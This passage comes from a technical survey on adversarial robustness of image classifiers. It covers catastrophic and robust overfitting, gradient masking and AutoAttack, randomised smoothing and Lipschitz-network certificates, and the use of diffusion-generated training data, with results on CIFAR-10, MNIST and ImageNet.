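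In catastrophic overfitting, a network switches to this second solution, often within a single epoch. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The network's accuracy was 88.6% on clean images and 78.4% under the attack used in training, but 0.0% under PGD and AutoAttack. It was also 0.0% under an ℓ2 attack, compared with 71.0% for a network trained on seven-step PGD.

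The same happens on larger images. Mehouachi and Jabari report that an ImageNet network trained with FGSM at ℓ∞ radius 6/255 had 48.55% clean accuracy but only 0.08% robust accuracy.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured how a network's accuracy changes with step length along the attack direction. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, and it collapsed at about epoch 13. Before the collapse, longer steps caused more errors. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step and rose again beyond that. Cross-sections of the input space showed a new decision boundary between the image and the end of the step.

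They also restarted training from epoch 12 and followed it batch by batch, with 196 batches per epoch:

| Batches | Accuracy under PGD | Steps in the FGSM direction | Nearest error (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–140 | network still robust | longer steps do more damage | far |
| 140–392 | falls to zero | almost harmless at every length | moves closer |
| 392–784 | stays at zero | short steps do more damage than long ones | close |

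The FGSM direction first becomes useless to the attacker, while the network is already losing robustness in other directions. The pocket of errors along the FGSM direction appears only later, as the input gradients rise rapidly. To estimate the distance to the nearest error, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the predicted boundary. DeepFool needed more iterations after the collapse, a sign that the boundary had become more curved.

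The loss surface distorts sooner around some images than others. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) sorted CIFAR-10 training images by the average length of their input gradients, then trained a new network with steps large enough to cause a collapse. The surface distorted first around the 10% of images with the longest gradients, where the loss peaked in the middle of the permitted range. It changed much less around the 10% with the shortest gradients. In their experiments, giving images with long gradients smaller steps prevented the collapse, even though the average step (10.8/255) was larger than the fixed step it replaced (8/255).

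A one-step attack can also become ineffective without a pocket of errors inside the permitted region. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained a network on a single step of DeepFool, which adjusts its length to stop just past the predicted boundary. That network collapsed more slowly, from about epoch 36 to epoch 65. The attack's steps became too short to be effective, and the network developed no new boundary along the attack direction. In both cases, the network adapted to the weakness of one particular attack. This differs from robust overfitting, which is a gap between training and test images.

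*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern that triggers a learned response in a network whatever else the image contains. On this account, the network learns to react to the one-step perturbation itself. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent the collapse. Limiting the size of the weights helped only partly, and the collapse could still recur.

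The problem can be detected during training with little compute. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked the distortion of a multi-step attack, which is the size of its final perturbation. Distortion dropped when FGSM training at 8/255 collapsed, as expected if the highest loss had moved from the edge of the region to its interior. Even a two-step attack that fooled the network on only 16% of images was enough to detect the collapse.

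### Does it happen under ℓ2?

The evidence above comes almost entirely from ℓ∞ training. Mehouachi and Jabari compared the two norms by training a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks. The ℓ∞ version at 8/255 collapsed, while the ℓ2 version at 32/255 remained stable against 50-step PGD. But the comparison changes the size of the perturbation as well as the norm. The ℓ2 radius of 32/255 is about 0.125, a quarter of the standard ℓ2 radius. A full ℓ∞ step of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, fourteen times the radius used in the ℓ2 version.

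Mehouachi and Jabari attribute the difference to gradients that concentrate on a few coordinates. An ℓ2 step follows the gradient g, whereas an ℓ∞ step follows only its signs. The cosine of the angle between the two steps is

‖g‖₁ / (‖g‖₂ √d), with ‖g‖₁ the sum of the absolute values of g.

If all coordinates of the gradient have the same magnitude, the cosine between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps is 1 and they point in the same direction. If nearly all of the gradient lies evenly in 300 of 3,072 coordinates, the cosine is about 0.31, an angle of 72°. Most of the ℓ∞ step then lies along coordinates where the gradient is close to zero and its sign is mostly noise. In the ℓ∞ experiments, the gradient became sharply more concentrated just as the network collapsed.

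They also trained networks with ℓp norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, where a larger p is closer to ℓ∞. Networks trained with p of 32 or more eventually collapsed, while those trained with p of 2 or 4 did not. But all of them used the same limit of 8/255, under which a perturbation's ℓ2 length could reach 0.03 at p = 2, 0.23 at p = 4 and 1.35 at p = 32, so length alone could explain much of this pattern.

Other evidence suggests that perturbation length is not the whole explanation. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments, plain FGSM training collapsed at radii above 5/255. When they started each step from a random point and did not clip the result back to the permitted region, the perturbations were about 15% longer on average than plain FGSM steps, yet training remained stable up to a radius of 11/255.

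A one-step ℓ2 attack can still go wrong if the gradient turns along the way. The worst perturbation on the surface points along the gradient at the perturbed image, while the one-step attack uses the gradient at the clean image. Mehouachi and Jabari show that repeated full-length steps converge to the worst perturbation if

2ε × (curvature of the loss) / (length of the gradient)

is below 1. Where the curvature and the gradient's length are equal, this quantity is 0.25 at ε = 0.125 and reaches 1 at ε = 0.5. Stability at 0.125 is therefore no guarantee of stability at the standard radius. MadryLab's ℓ2 models, which trained on multi-step attacks, have no such reversal in their accuracy at any of the radii tested.

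### Gradient masking, and attacks that guard against it

Catastrophic overfitting is one form of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because its gradients don't guide the attack to adversarial examples. The scale of the scores can also cause masking. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its predictions or robust radii. But if the correct label led by 5, it now leads by 5,000, so the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust even if it isn't.

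AutoAttack, the set of attacks used for the RobustBench leaderboard, combines four searches with different weaknesses. According to Croce and colleagues, each search runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break.

1. PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts automatically, so that a badly chosen step cannot make the network look robust.
2. The same attack on a loss that divides the correct label's lead by another difference between scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 does not change this ratio.
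3. FAB, a minimum-distance attack aimed at particular wrong labels.
4. Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and so does not depend on gradients at all.

On Johnson and Rim's ordinary MNIST network, 20 runs of PGD missed about two thirds of the images that AutoAttack could break. But for three of the strongest ℓ∞ models on the early leaderboard, adding a further attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points.

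AutoAttack can still fail on defences that block gradients by design. RobustBench therefore excludes networks that have zero gradients almost everywhere, make random choices, or solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. AutoAttack also warns when a result looks unreliable, and researchers then have to design an attack for that specific defence.

A fixed-radius search that stays near the surface of the ball can miss errors closer to the image. Minimum-distance attacks guard against this. Scionis and colleagues introduce a version of PGD that changes its radius as it runs. It shrinks the ball towards the shortest perturbation found so far after each success and expands it after each failure, so it keeps looking for closer errors once it has found one. However, all the attacks in their collection rely on gradients, and they warn that their results are not reliable for defences that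 hide gradients.

### Proofs for a smoothed classifier

Ruling out errors altogether requires a certificate, but useful certificates are very difficult to compute for an ordinary adversarially trained network. Randomised smoothing avoids this difficulty by changing the classifier. It uses the network to classify many copies of the image, each with its own Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label.

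Let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

with Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. Raising p to 0.99 increases it to 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case. Suppose the network gives the winning label on one side of a flat boundary at distance t from the image, and another label beyond it. A noisy copy stays on the image's side with probability p = Φ(t/σ), so t = σΦ⁻¹(p). The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, shows that no other arrangement of labels with the same p makes the winning label's probability fall faster as the image moves. In the example above, moving the image by 0.5 lowers p from 0.9 to 0.61 at worst. At a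 distance of 0.64 this lower bound reaches one half, and the label may change.

In practice p is unknown, so a program estimates a lower bound for it from a finite number of noisy copies. Even if all of 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound is only 0.99993 when we accept a 0.1% chance that it is wrong, and this limits the certified radius to 3.8σ.

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the underlying network. With p = 0.9, the network gives a tenth of the noisy copies some other label, and it may even misclassify the clean image. The guarantee holds only for predictions made by majority vote, each of which requires running the network many times.

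The noise also makes images much harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, over forty times the certified radius in the example. More noise permits larger certified radii but obscures more of the image, so clean accuracy falls.

### Adversarial training for the smoothed classifier

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used adversarial training to raise p. Ordinary adversarial training was not enough, because its perturbations are chosen to fool the network on a single image, not to change the vote. The paper's method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier instead. It estimates the average probability of the correct label over a few noisy copies of the image, then uses PGD to find a perturbation within an ℓ2 ball that lowers this average. SmoothAdv then trains the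 network on noisy copies of the perturbed image.

It matters whether an attack averages the probabilities before computing the loss or averages the losses themselves. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another. The average probability is 0.45, which gives a loss of 0.80. Averaging the two losses instead gives 3.5, almost all of it from the second copy. An attack on the average loss would mainly make the network extremely wrong on a few copies, which hardly affects the vote. Earlier attacks on the average loss had not worked well.

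The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as shown. Each figure is for the best model at that radius, so no single model achieves the whole row.

| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv with pre-training and extra unlabelled images | 81% | 63% | 37% | 29% | 18% |

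On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at radius 2. The certificate did not change, so the whole gain came from a network that classifies noisy images more consistently. A heuristic training method thus produced proven robustness. Extra data helped mainly at small radii.

More recent work removes the noise before classification. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, as highly effective denoisers that achieve state-of-the-art certificates without special training. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) pairs a diffusion model with a pre-trained ImageNet classifier whose ordinary accuracy is 88.6%. The radius formula still applies because the denoiser and classifier together act as the underlying network.

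A denoiser can misestimate the noise and pass a distorted image to the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the most damaging of these errors, which is another use of adversarial training. On MNIST, this raised certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

### Networks with a built-in limit

A second kind of certificate covers the network itself. It uses a Lipschitz constant of the network, which is a number K such that moving an input by a distance r never moves the scores by more than Kr. If the correct label's score leads every other score by at least m, no perturbation smaller than m/(√2K) can change the prediction. The discussion of the Jacobian gave the same bound within one linear region, but with a global K it holds everywhere. The certificate needs only one run of the network and involves no chance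 of error.

Multiplying the spectral norms of the layers gives a valid K, but it is often too large to be useful. Networks designed for certification avoid this with layers built from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each layer then has a spectral norm of exactly 1, so the product of the norms is also 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) reviews ten years of such designs and describes a narrowing gap between certified and empirical robustness.

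Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, which had kept these networks small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update each matrix by multiplying it by a slight rotation. They approximate this update to save computation and correct the approximation at the end of each epoch. They also replace convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. These changes let them train networks with up to two billion parameters.

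The standard test radii for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. BRONet, the network from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), was among the best earlier designs.

| Network | Clean | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
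| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet's layers, with generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Training on images from a diffusion model helped more than the new design did, especially at the largest radius. LipNeXt's advantage is greater in clean accuracy than in certified accuracy at radius 0.42. The BRONet paper offers a possible reason. Its theory and experiments indicate that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to learn large margins.

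On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues certified 22.4% of images at radius 1, a large gain over the 14.2% certified by the earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison. SmoothAdv had already certified 28% at radius 2 in 2019. Lipschitz networks still lose a lot of accuracy on large images, but their proof is deterministic and takes less computation.

At the scale of the usual CIFAR-10 radius, the three approaches compare as follows:

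| Approach | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy | What the figure establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 0.5 | 0.5 | 70% | PGD found no error for these images |
| SmoothAdv | 0.5 | 58%, or 63% with extra data | the majority vote is very likely correct throughout the ball |
| LipNeXt with generated images | 0.42 | 56% | the network itself is correct throughout the ball |

The first figure is an upper bound on its network's true robust accuracy, and the other two are lower bounds for different classifiers, so the differences between them do not measure how many errors PGD missed. For the adversarially trained network, the known errors affect about 30% of images. For the other 70%, the evidence for robustness throughout the ball is that strong and varied attacks have failed.

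## How much robustness carries over from training images to new ones?

An adversarially trained network is usually much more robust around its training images than around new ones. The robust generalisation gap measures this difference as robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set, both under the same attack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same definition.

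Robust accuracy can be much lower on new images than on training images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ attacks until it withstood them on nearly every training image. On test images its robust accuracy was 47%, about 50 points lower, although its clean accuracy was about 87%. Ordinary training leaves a much smaller gap. A network that makes almost no errors on clean CIFAR-10 training images gets only about 4% of clean test images wrong, according to Tian and Mao's *On Robust Overfitting* (2023).

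### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that as adversarial training continues, robust accuracy on training images keeps rising, while robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls. They named this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely harms test accuracy, even after the network fits every training image.

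Their ℓ2 runs used a radius of 128/255, or about 0.5, and PGD with ten steps of 15/255. They trained a ResNet-18 and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. For ImageNet, they continued training MadryLab's published networks. The ℓ∞ runs used a radius of 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy on test images at the best epoch and at the end of training. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

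| Dataset | ℓ2, best | ℓ2, end | ℓ∞, best | ℓ∞, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 74.8% | 73.6% | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.0% | 5.2% | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 network lost 2.7 points and the ℓ∞ network lost 8.2, though the latter was also wider. On CIFAR-100, where both runs used the same architecture, the ℓ2 network lost 5.7 points and the ℓ∞ network lost 6.7. Robust overfitting therefore also occurs in ℓ2 training, sometimes almost as badly as in ℓ∞ training.

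The paper gives the ImageNet ℓ2 radius as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places. It was probably 3, because the best robust accuracy of 37.0% is close to the 35.16% MadryLab measured for its own network at that radius, and well below the 54.42% it measured at 0.5. Clean accuracy also fell from 59.9% to 36.8% in the same run, so the drop in robust accuracy to 5.2% reflects more than a loss of robustness.

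On CIFAR-10, a drop in robustness may not show up in clean accuracy. In the ℓ2 run, clean accuracy was 88.7% at the most robust epoch and 89.0% at the end of training, so choosing between the two networks by clean accuracy alone would have meant keeping the less robust one.

These test accuracies also limit how large the gap can be. At the end of the ℓ2 run on CIFAR-10, PGD could fool the network on 31.1% of test images, so the gap was at most 31.1 points, however well the network fitted its training images. In the ℓ∞ run, the limit was 51.4 points.

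Rice and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step ℓ2 attacks at the same radius, which is the standard one for that dataset. Its robust accuracy peaked at 70.8% and fell to 68.4% by the end of training. It therefore overfitted like the others, but it did not suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which a network loses all robustness to multi-step attacks.

Most of the decline in robust test accuracy follows the first cut in the learning rate. Accuracy jumps immediately after the cut and then starts to fall. In ℓ∞ experiments, Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules, but these only lowered the peak accuracy. Larger networks reached a higher peak, but their accuracy also declined afterwards.

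The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. A thousand held-out CIFAR-10 images were enough to choose a near-best epoch. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the chosen network had a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, compared with a high of 53.3% across all epochs.

Early stopping also affects comparisons between methods, and much of the apparent progress in training methods came from stopping at the right time. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty for changes in the prediction between the clean and the attacked image. Its reported ℓ∞ accuracy of 56.6%, which had looked like a clear advance, came from an early checkpoint. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from plain PGD training with the same architecture, attack and early stopping.

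### Test images far from the training data

Early stopping prevents the late decline but leaves most of the gap. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked whether the remaining failures occur on test images unlike the training images.

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how alike two images are, so the researchers ran every image through a neural network and compared the values in one of its last layers. They measured a test image's distance from the training data as the average ℓ2 distance between its values and those of the five nearest training images. They then used ℓ∞ attacks on networks trained with ℓ∞ perturbations, attacking only test images that the networks classified correctly. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), the attacks succeeded more often on images farther from the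 training data. The trend was the same whether the values came from a robust or an ordinary network, and on CIFAR-10 it held with 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours instead of five.

They also compared datasets. The attack succeeded on 6.4% of Fashion-MNIST images, 9.7% of MNIST images and 37.9% of CIFAR-10 images, and CIFAR-10 test images were also the furthest from their training data. This comparison is weaker evidence because the radii differed (0.1, 0.3 and 8/255, respectively). The trend within each dataset avoids this problem but is still a correlation. Unusual images may be harder to classify robustly for reasons other than a lack of similar training images.

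Zhang and colleagues then looked for images that a network classifies correctly but not robustly, which they call blind spots. Small changes in contrast or brightness were enough to produce them. With pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, they replaced each value x by αx + β, with α slightly below 1 and β at or slightly above 0. The digits remained easy to read, and the MNIST network's clean accuracy stayed between 98.1% and 98.5%, but the network lost almost all its robustness. With α = 0.8 and β = 0, for example, the attack's success rate rose from 9.7% to 94.85%.

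Judging from the numbers, the cause seems to be that lowering the contrast turns the black background slightly grey, so the attacker can make it brighter than any background the network was trained on. Their more general explanation is that the change moves the images away from the training data, but the images' distances from that data stayed almost the same. The table converts pixel values to the usual scale from 0 to 1. Some rows use a smaller attack radius, 0.3α, to allow for the lower contrast.

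| α | β | Attack radius (ℓ∞) | Brightest value for a black pixel | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.2% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 94.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

All thirteen of their MNIST results follow this order. The network has probably learned to ignore pixel values up to about 0.3, the highest value a black pixel could reach during training, and it loses its robustness soon after perturbations exceed that size. This is still a failure to generalise, but it depends on MNIST's plain backgrounds and the ℓ∞ norm.

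The study includes one ℓ2 case. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi had trained a network against an attacker penalised for squared distance rather than held to a fixed limit. Zhang and colleagues attacked it on MNIST at ℓ2 radius 2, and the attack succeeded on 12.2% of the original images. With α = 0.95 and β = 0, which moves an image by at most 0.7 in ℓ2 distance, success rose to 27.05%. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, which can move an image by up to 2.8, it rose to 58.9%. Clean accuracy stayed above 98% in every case. Small contrast changes therefore weaken ℓ2 robustness too, but much less abruptly than in the ℓ∞ network.

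### A proof that robustness can need more data

One explanation for the gap is that 50,000 images are enough to learn to classify accurately but too few to learn to do so robustly. Schmidt and colleagues prove that such a difference can exist in a simple model with two classes of points in d dimensions. Each class has a spherical Gaussian distribution, one centred at θ and the other at −θ. The length of θ is √d, so a typical coordinate has magnitude about 1. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of a small constant times d^(1/4).

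A single labelled example is enough to classify 99% of new points correctly. The learner uses the example, multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier. Robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of a fixed size ε takes many more examples. Averaging on the order of ε²√d of them is enough, but with fewer than about ε²√d/log d, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing.

Suppose d is 3,072, as for CIFAR-10, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.72. A classifier built from one example gets more than 99.9% of new points right. But its weights consist mostly of the noise in that example, spread over thousands of coordinates, each of which an attacker can exploit. The table gives the perturbation size at which robust accuracy falls to 50%.

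| Weights | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| one example | 0.33 | 14.4 |
| average of 14 examples | 0.86 | 39.3 |
| true centre θ | 1.00 | 55.4 |

Schmidt and colleagues leave ℓ2 attacks to future work, but the last column gives the average distance to the decision boundary, which shows that more examples help against ℓ2 attacks too. Fewer are needed when the radius is small, because a single example already gives robustness up to an ℓ2 radius of order d^(1/4). An ℓ∞ attacker with a fixed ε can make perturbations whose ℓ2 length grows like √d, much faster than d^(1/4).

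The number of training examples needed for robustness depends on the type of data. In a second model, every coordinate is 1 or −1, roughly like the black and white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust to ℓ∞ attacks. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 does not, because rounding removes any small change to a coordinate. This is consistent with the threshold that the MNIST network seems to have learned. Rounding is a weaker defence against ℓ2 attacks, because the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few coordinates and push them across the threshold.

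Experiments on real images are consistent with the theorem about Gaussian data. When Schmidt and colleagues trained on subsets of SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. But we cannot use the theorem to work out how many images CIFAR-10 requires, and a shortage of data does not by itself explain why robust test accuracy falls late in training.

### What goes wrong late in training?

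Tian and Mao examined the perturbed images for the cause of the late decline. They ran ℓ∞ adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved the network at a series of checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they attacked all the training and test images with PGD and kept the results as a fixed dataset. They then trained a randomly initialised network on the perturbed training images, with no further attacks, and measured its error on the perturbed test images.

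Between the 80th and 120th checkpoints, the new networks' test error rose from 3.6% to 23.89%. The robust generalisation gap of the original network widened over the same period. The pattern was similar on two other datasets:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | New network's test error, earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 3.6% | 23.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 19% | 48.99% |
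| ImageNet, reduced to 10 classes | 4/255 | 21.65% | 38.52% |

On MNIST at ℓ∞ radius 0.3, robust overfitting did not occur, and the new networks' error stayed low throughout. On CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay reduced both the gap and the new networks' error.

The new networks never shared parameters with the original one, so the perturbed images from late checkpoints must themselves be harder to learn from. Tian and Mao attribute this to local dispersion, their term for how much the perturbations spread out near a given input. As training goes on, the perturbations get shorter, but their directions spread out further. Tian and Mao also prove a generalisation error bound that grows with local dispersion.

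The direction of causation is less clear. Overfitting may itself cause a network to produce erratic perturbations. The attack also uses each image's correct label, even for test images, so the perturbations may carry information about the label. An error of 3.6%, slightly below the usual error on clean images, is consistent with this. If so, the error could rise partly because this information becomes harder to read.

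Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to particular training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by their average loss under attack over all of training. The easiest images in each class look much alike, while the hardest are varied, and some are ambiguous or have the wrong label. They then trained ResNet-18s on subsets of 10,000 images, using PGD at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Training on the easiest 10,000 produced no robust overfitting, training on a random 10,000 produced some, and training on the hardest 10,000 failed and overfitted even more.

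When trained on the full dataset, the network fitted the easy images first. Robust test accuracy began to fall when the loss on the hard images started to drop quickly. Liu and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for ℓ2 attacks and that larger radii make the overfitting worse. For logistic regression under ℓ2 attacks, they prove that training on harder examples lowers robust test accuracy by an amount that grows with the radius. This is consistent with the max-margin result for linear classifiers, in which only the examples closest to the boundary determine the final direction.

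The hard images still contain useful information, and the damage comes from fitting them completely, so removing them is not a solution. When Liu and colleagues added images in order of difficulty, robust accuracy kept improving as long as they used early stopping.

Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, link robust overfitting to overconfidence. On CIFAR-10, the network from the last epoch assigned nearly all its attacked training images to the correct class, while the best network was less certain. This partly restates the gap, because a network that fits its attacked training images is bound to be confident about them. Their stronger evidence is that robust overfitting fell when they adjusted training so that the attack produced images about which the network was less certain.

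These accounts may describe the same process at different points. Late in training, the network fits its hardest images confidently, which could make its gradients, and so the perturbations, more erratic. But researchers have not agreed on one cause. Tian and Mao mention two earlier papers that contradict each other: one attributes the problem to fitting images with a high adversarial loss, the other to fitting images with a low one. They also note that remedies based on these theories had improved robust test accuracy by only a few points.

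### When adversarial training makes robustness worse

With very little data, adversarial training can produce a less robust network than ordinary training. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove this for linear classifiers with fewer examples than dimensions. In their model, the first coordinate is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the rest are noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate.

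During training, the attack moves the two classes closer together along the one coordinate that matters. In high dimensions, a few noisy points are far apart in the other coordinates, so the max-margin classifier relies more on those coordinates. With r = 12, 1,000 dimensions, 50 examples and an attack of size 4.5, the paper's formula gives a robust error of about 2% after ordinary training and about 31% after adversarial training.

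This cannot happen with ℓ2 attacks in the same linear model if the radius is smaller than the margin, because adversarial and ordinary training then lead to the same max-margin direction. The result depends on what Clarysse and colleagues call a directed attack, which concentrates on the features that define the class.

Their image experiments also used directed attacks. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, the attacker blacked out a 2-by-2 square. In a dataset of land birds and water birds, the attacker blurred the bird or changed the lighting on it. With 20 bird images, adversarial training increased the robust error for both blurring and lighting changes. It helped against blurring with 50 images, and against lighting changes with more than about 200. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, ℓ2 adversarial training improved even clean accuracy on small datasets.

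### What narrows the gap?

Most standard remedies for overfitting add little to early stopping. Rice and colleagues tested several on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, including cutout, which hides a random square of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Method | Robust accuracy, best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
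| Weight decay, best setting | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images, labelled by a classifier | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only the extra images clearly raised peak robust accuracy. They came from a large web collection, and an ordinary classifier labelled them. Robust accuracy fluctuated a lot at the end of that run, so early stopping was still necessary.

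Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training and uses it as the final network. At the usual decay rate of 0.995 per update, the average covers roughly the last 200 updates. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports that weight averaging raises accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by about one percentage point. Data augmentation sometimes works better when combined with weight averaging.

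Gowal and colleagues suggest that augmentation fails because the altered images stay too close to the originals. They used another network's feature space to find the nearest neighbour of each of 10,000 mixup images among training images, test images and the other mixup images. The nearest neighbour was a training image in 90% of cases and a test image in only 4%. For images from a diffusion model, it was a training image in 29% of cases and a test image in another 29%.

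This suggested using a generative model to enlarge the training set. Gowal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images alone, generated a million images, and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, repeated the approach with a newer diffusion model that generates images of a chosen class. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 128/255. All the results use the same large WideResNet, tested with AutoAttack or a slightly stronger combination of attacks.

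| Generated images | Source | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | earlier work by Gowal's group | 90.90% | 74.50% |
| 1 million | Gowal and colleagues | 90.83% | 78.31% |
| 1 million, newer model | Wang and colleagues | 94.47% | 81.16% |
| 50 million, newer model | Wang and colleagues | 95.54% | 84.86% |

Generated images reduced the robust error from 25.5% to 15.1% and also improved clean accuracy. Some of the gain in the last row comes from training for five times as many epochs. Without generated images, longer training would have increased overfitting instead.

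Wang and colleagues measured how the number of generated images affects robust overfitting, using a smaller WideResNet and ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. Each epoch contained 50,000 images, so adding generated images did not make training longer.

| Generated images | Robust accuracy (ℓ∞), best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
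| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the accuracy gap between training and test images reached nearly 60 points by the end of training. With 500,000 or more generated images, robust overfitting disappeared, and the network could benefit from training longer. With 20 million, its accuracy rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400. With a million, none of the five more elaborate augmentation methods that Wang and colleagues tried did better than ordinary cropping and flipping.

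Images generated by a diffusion model can improve robustness even though the model learns from the same 50,000 images as the classifier. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every algorithm that starts from a given set of examples, including one that first trains a generator, so generated images cannot overcome a true shortage of information. Their success means that direct adversarial training used its images poorly, and that part of the gap on CIFAR-10 was not due to a fundamental limit.

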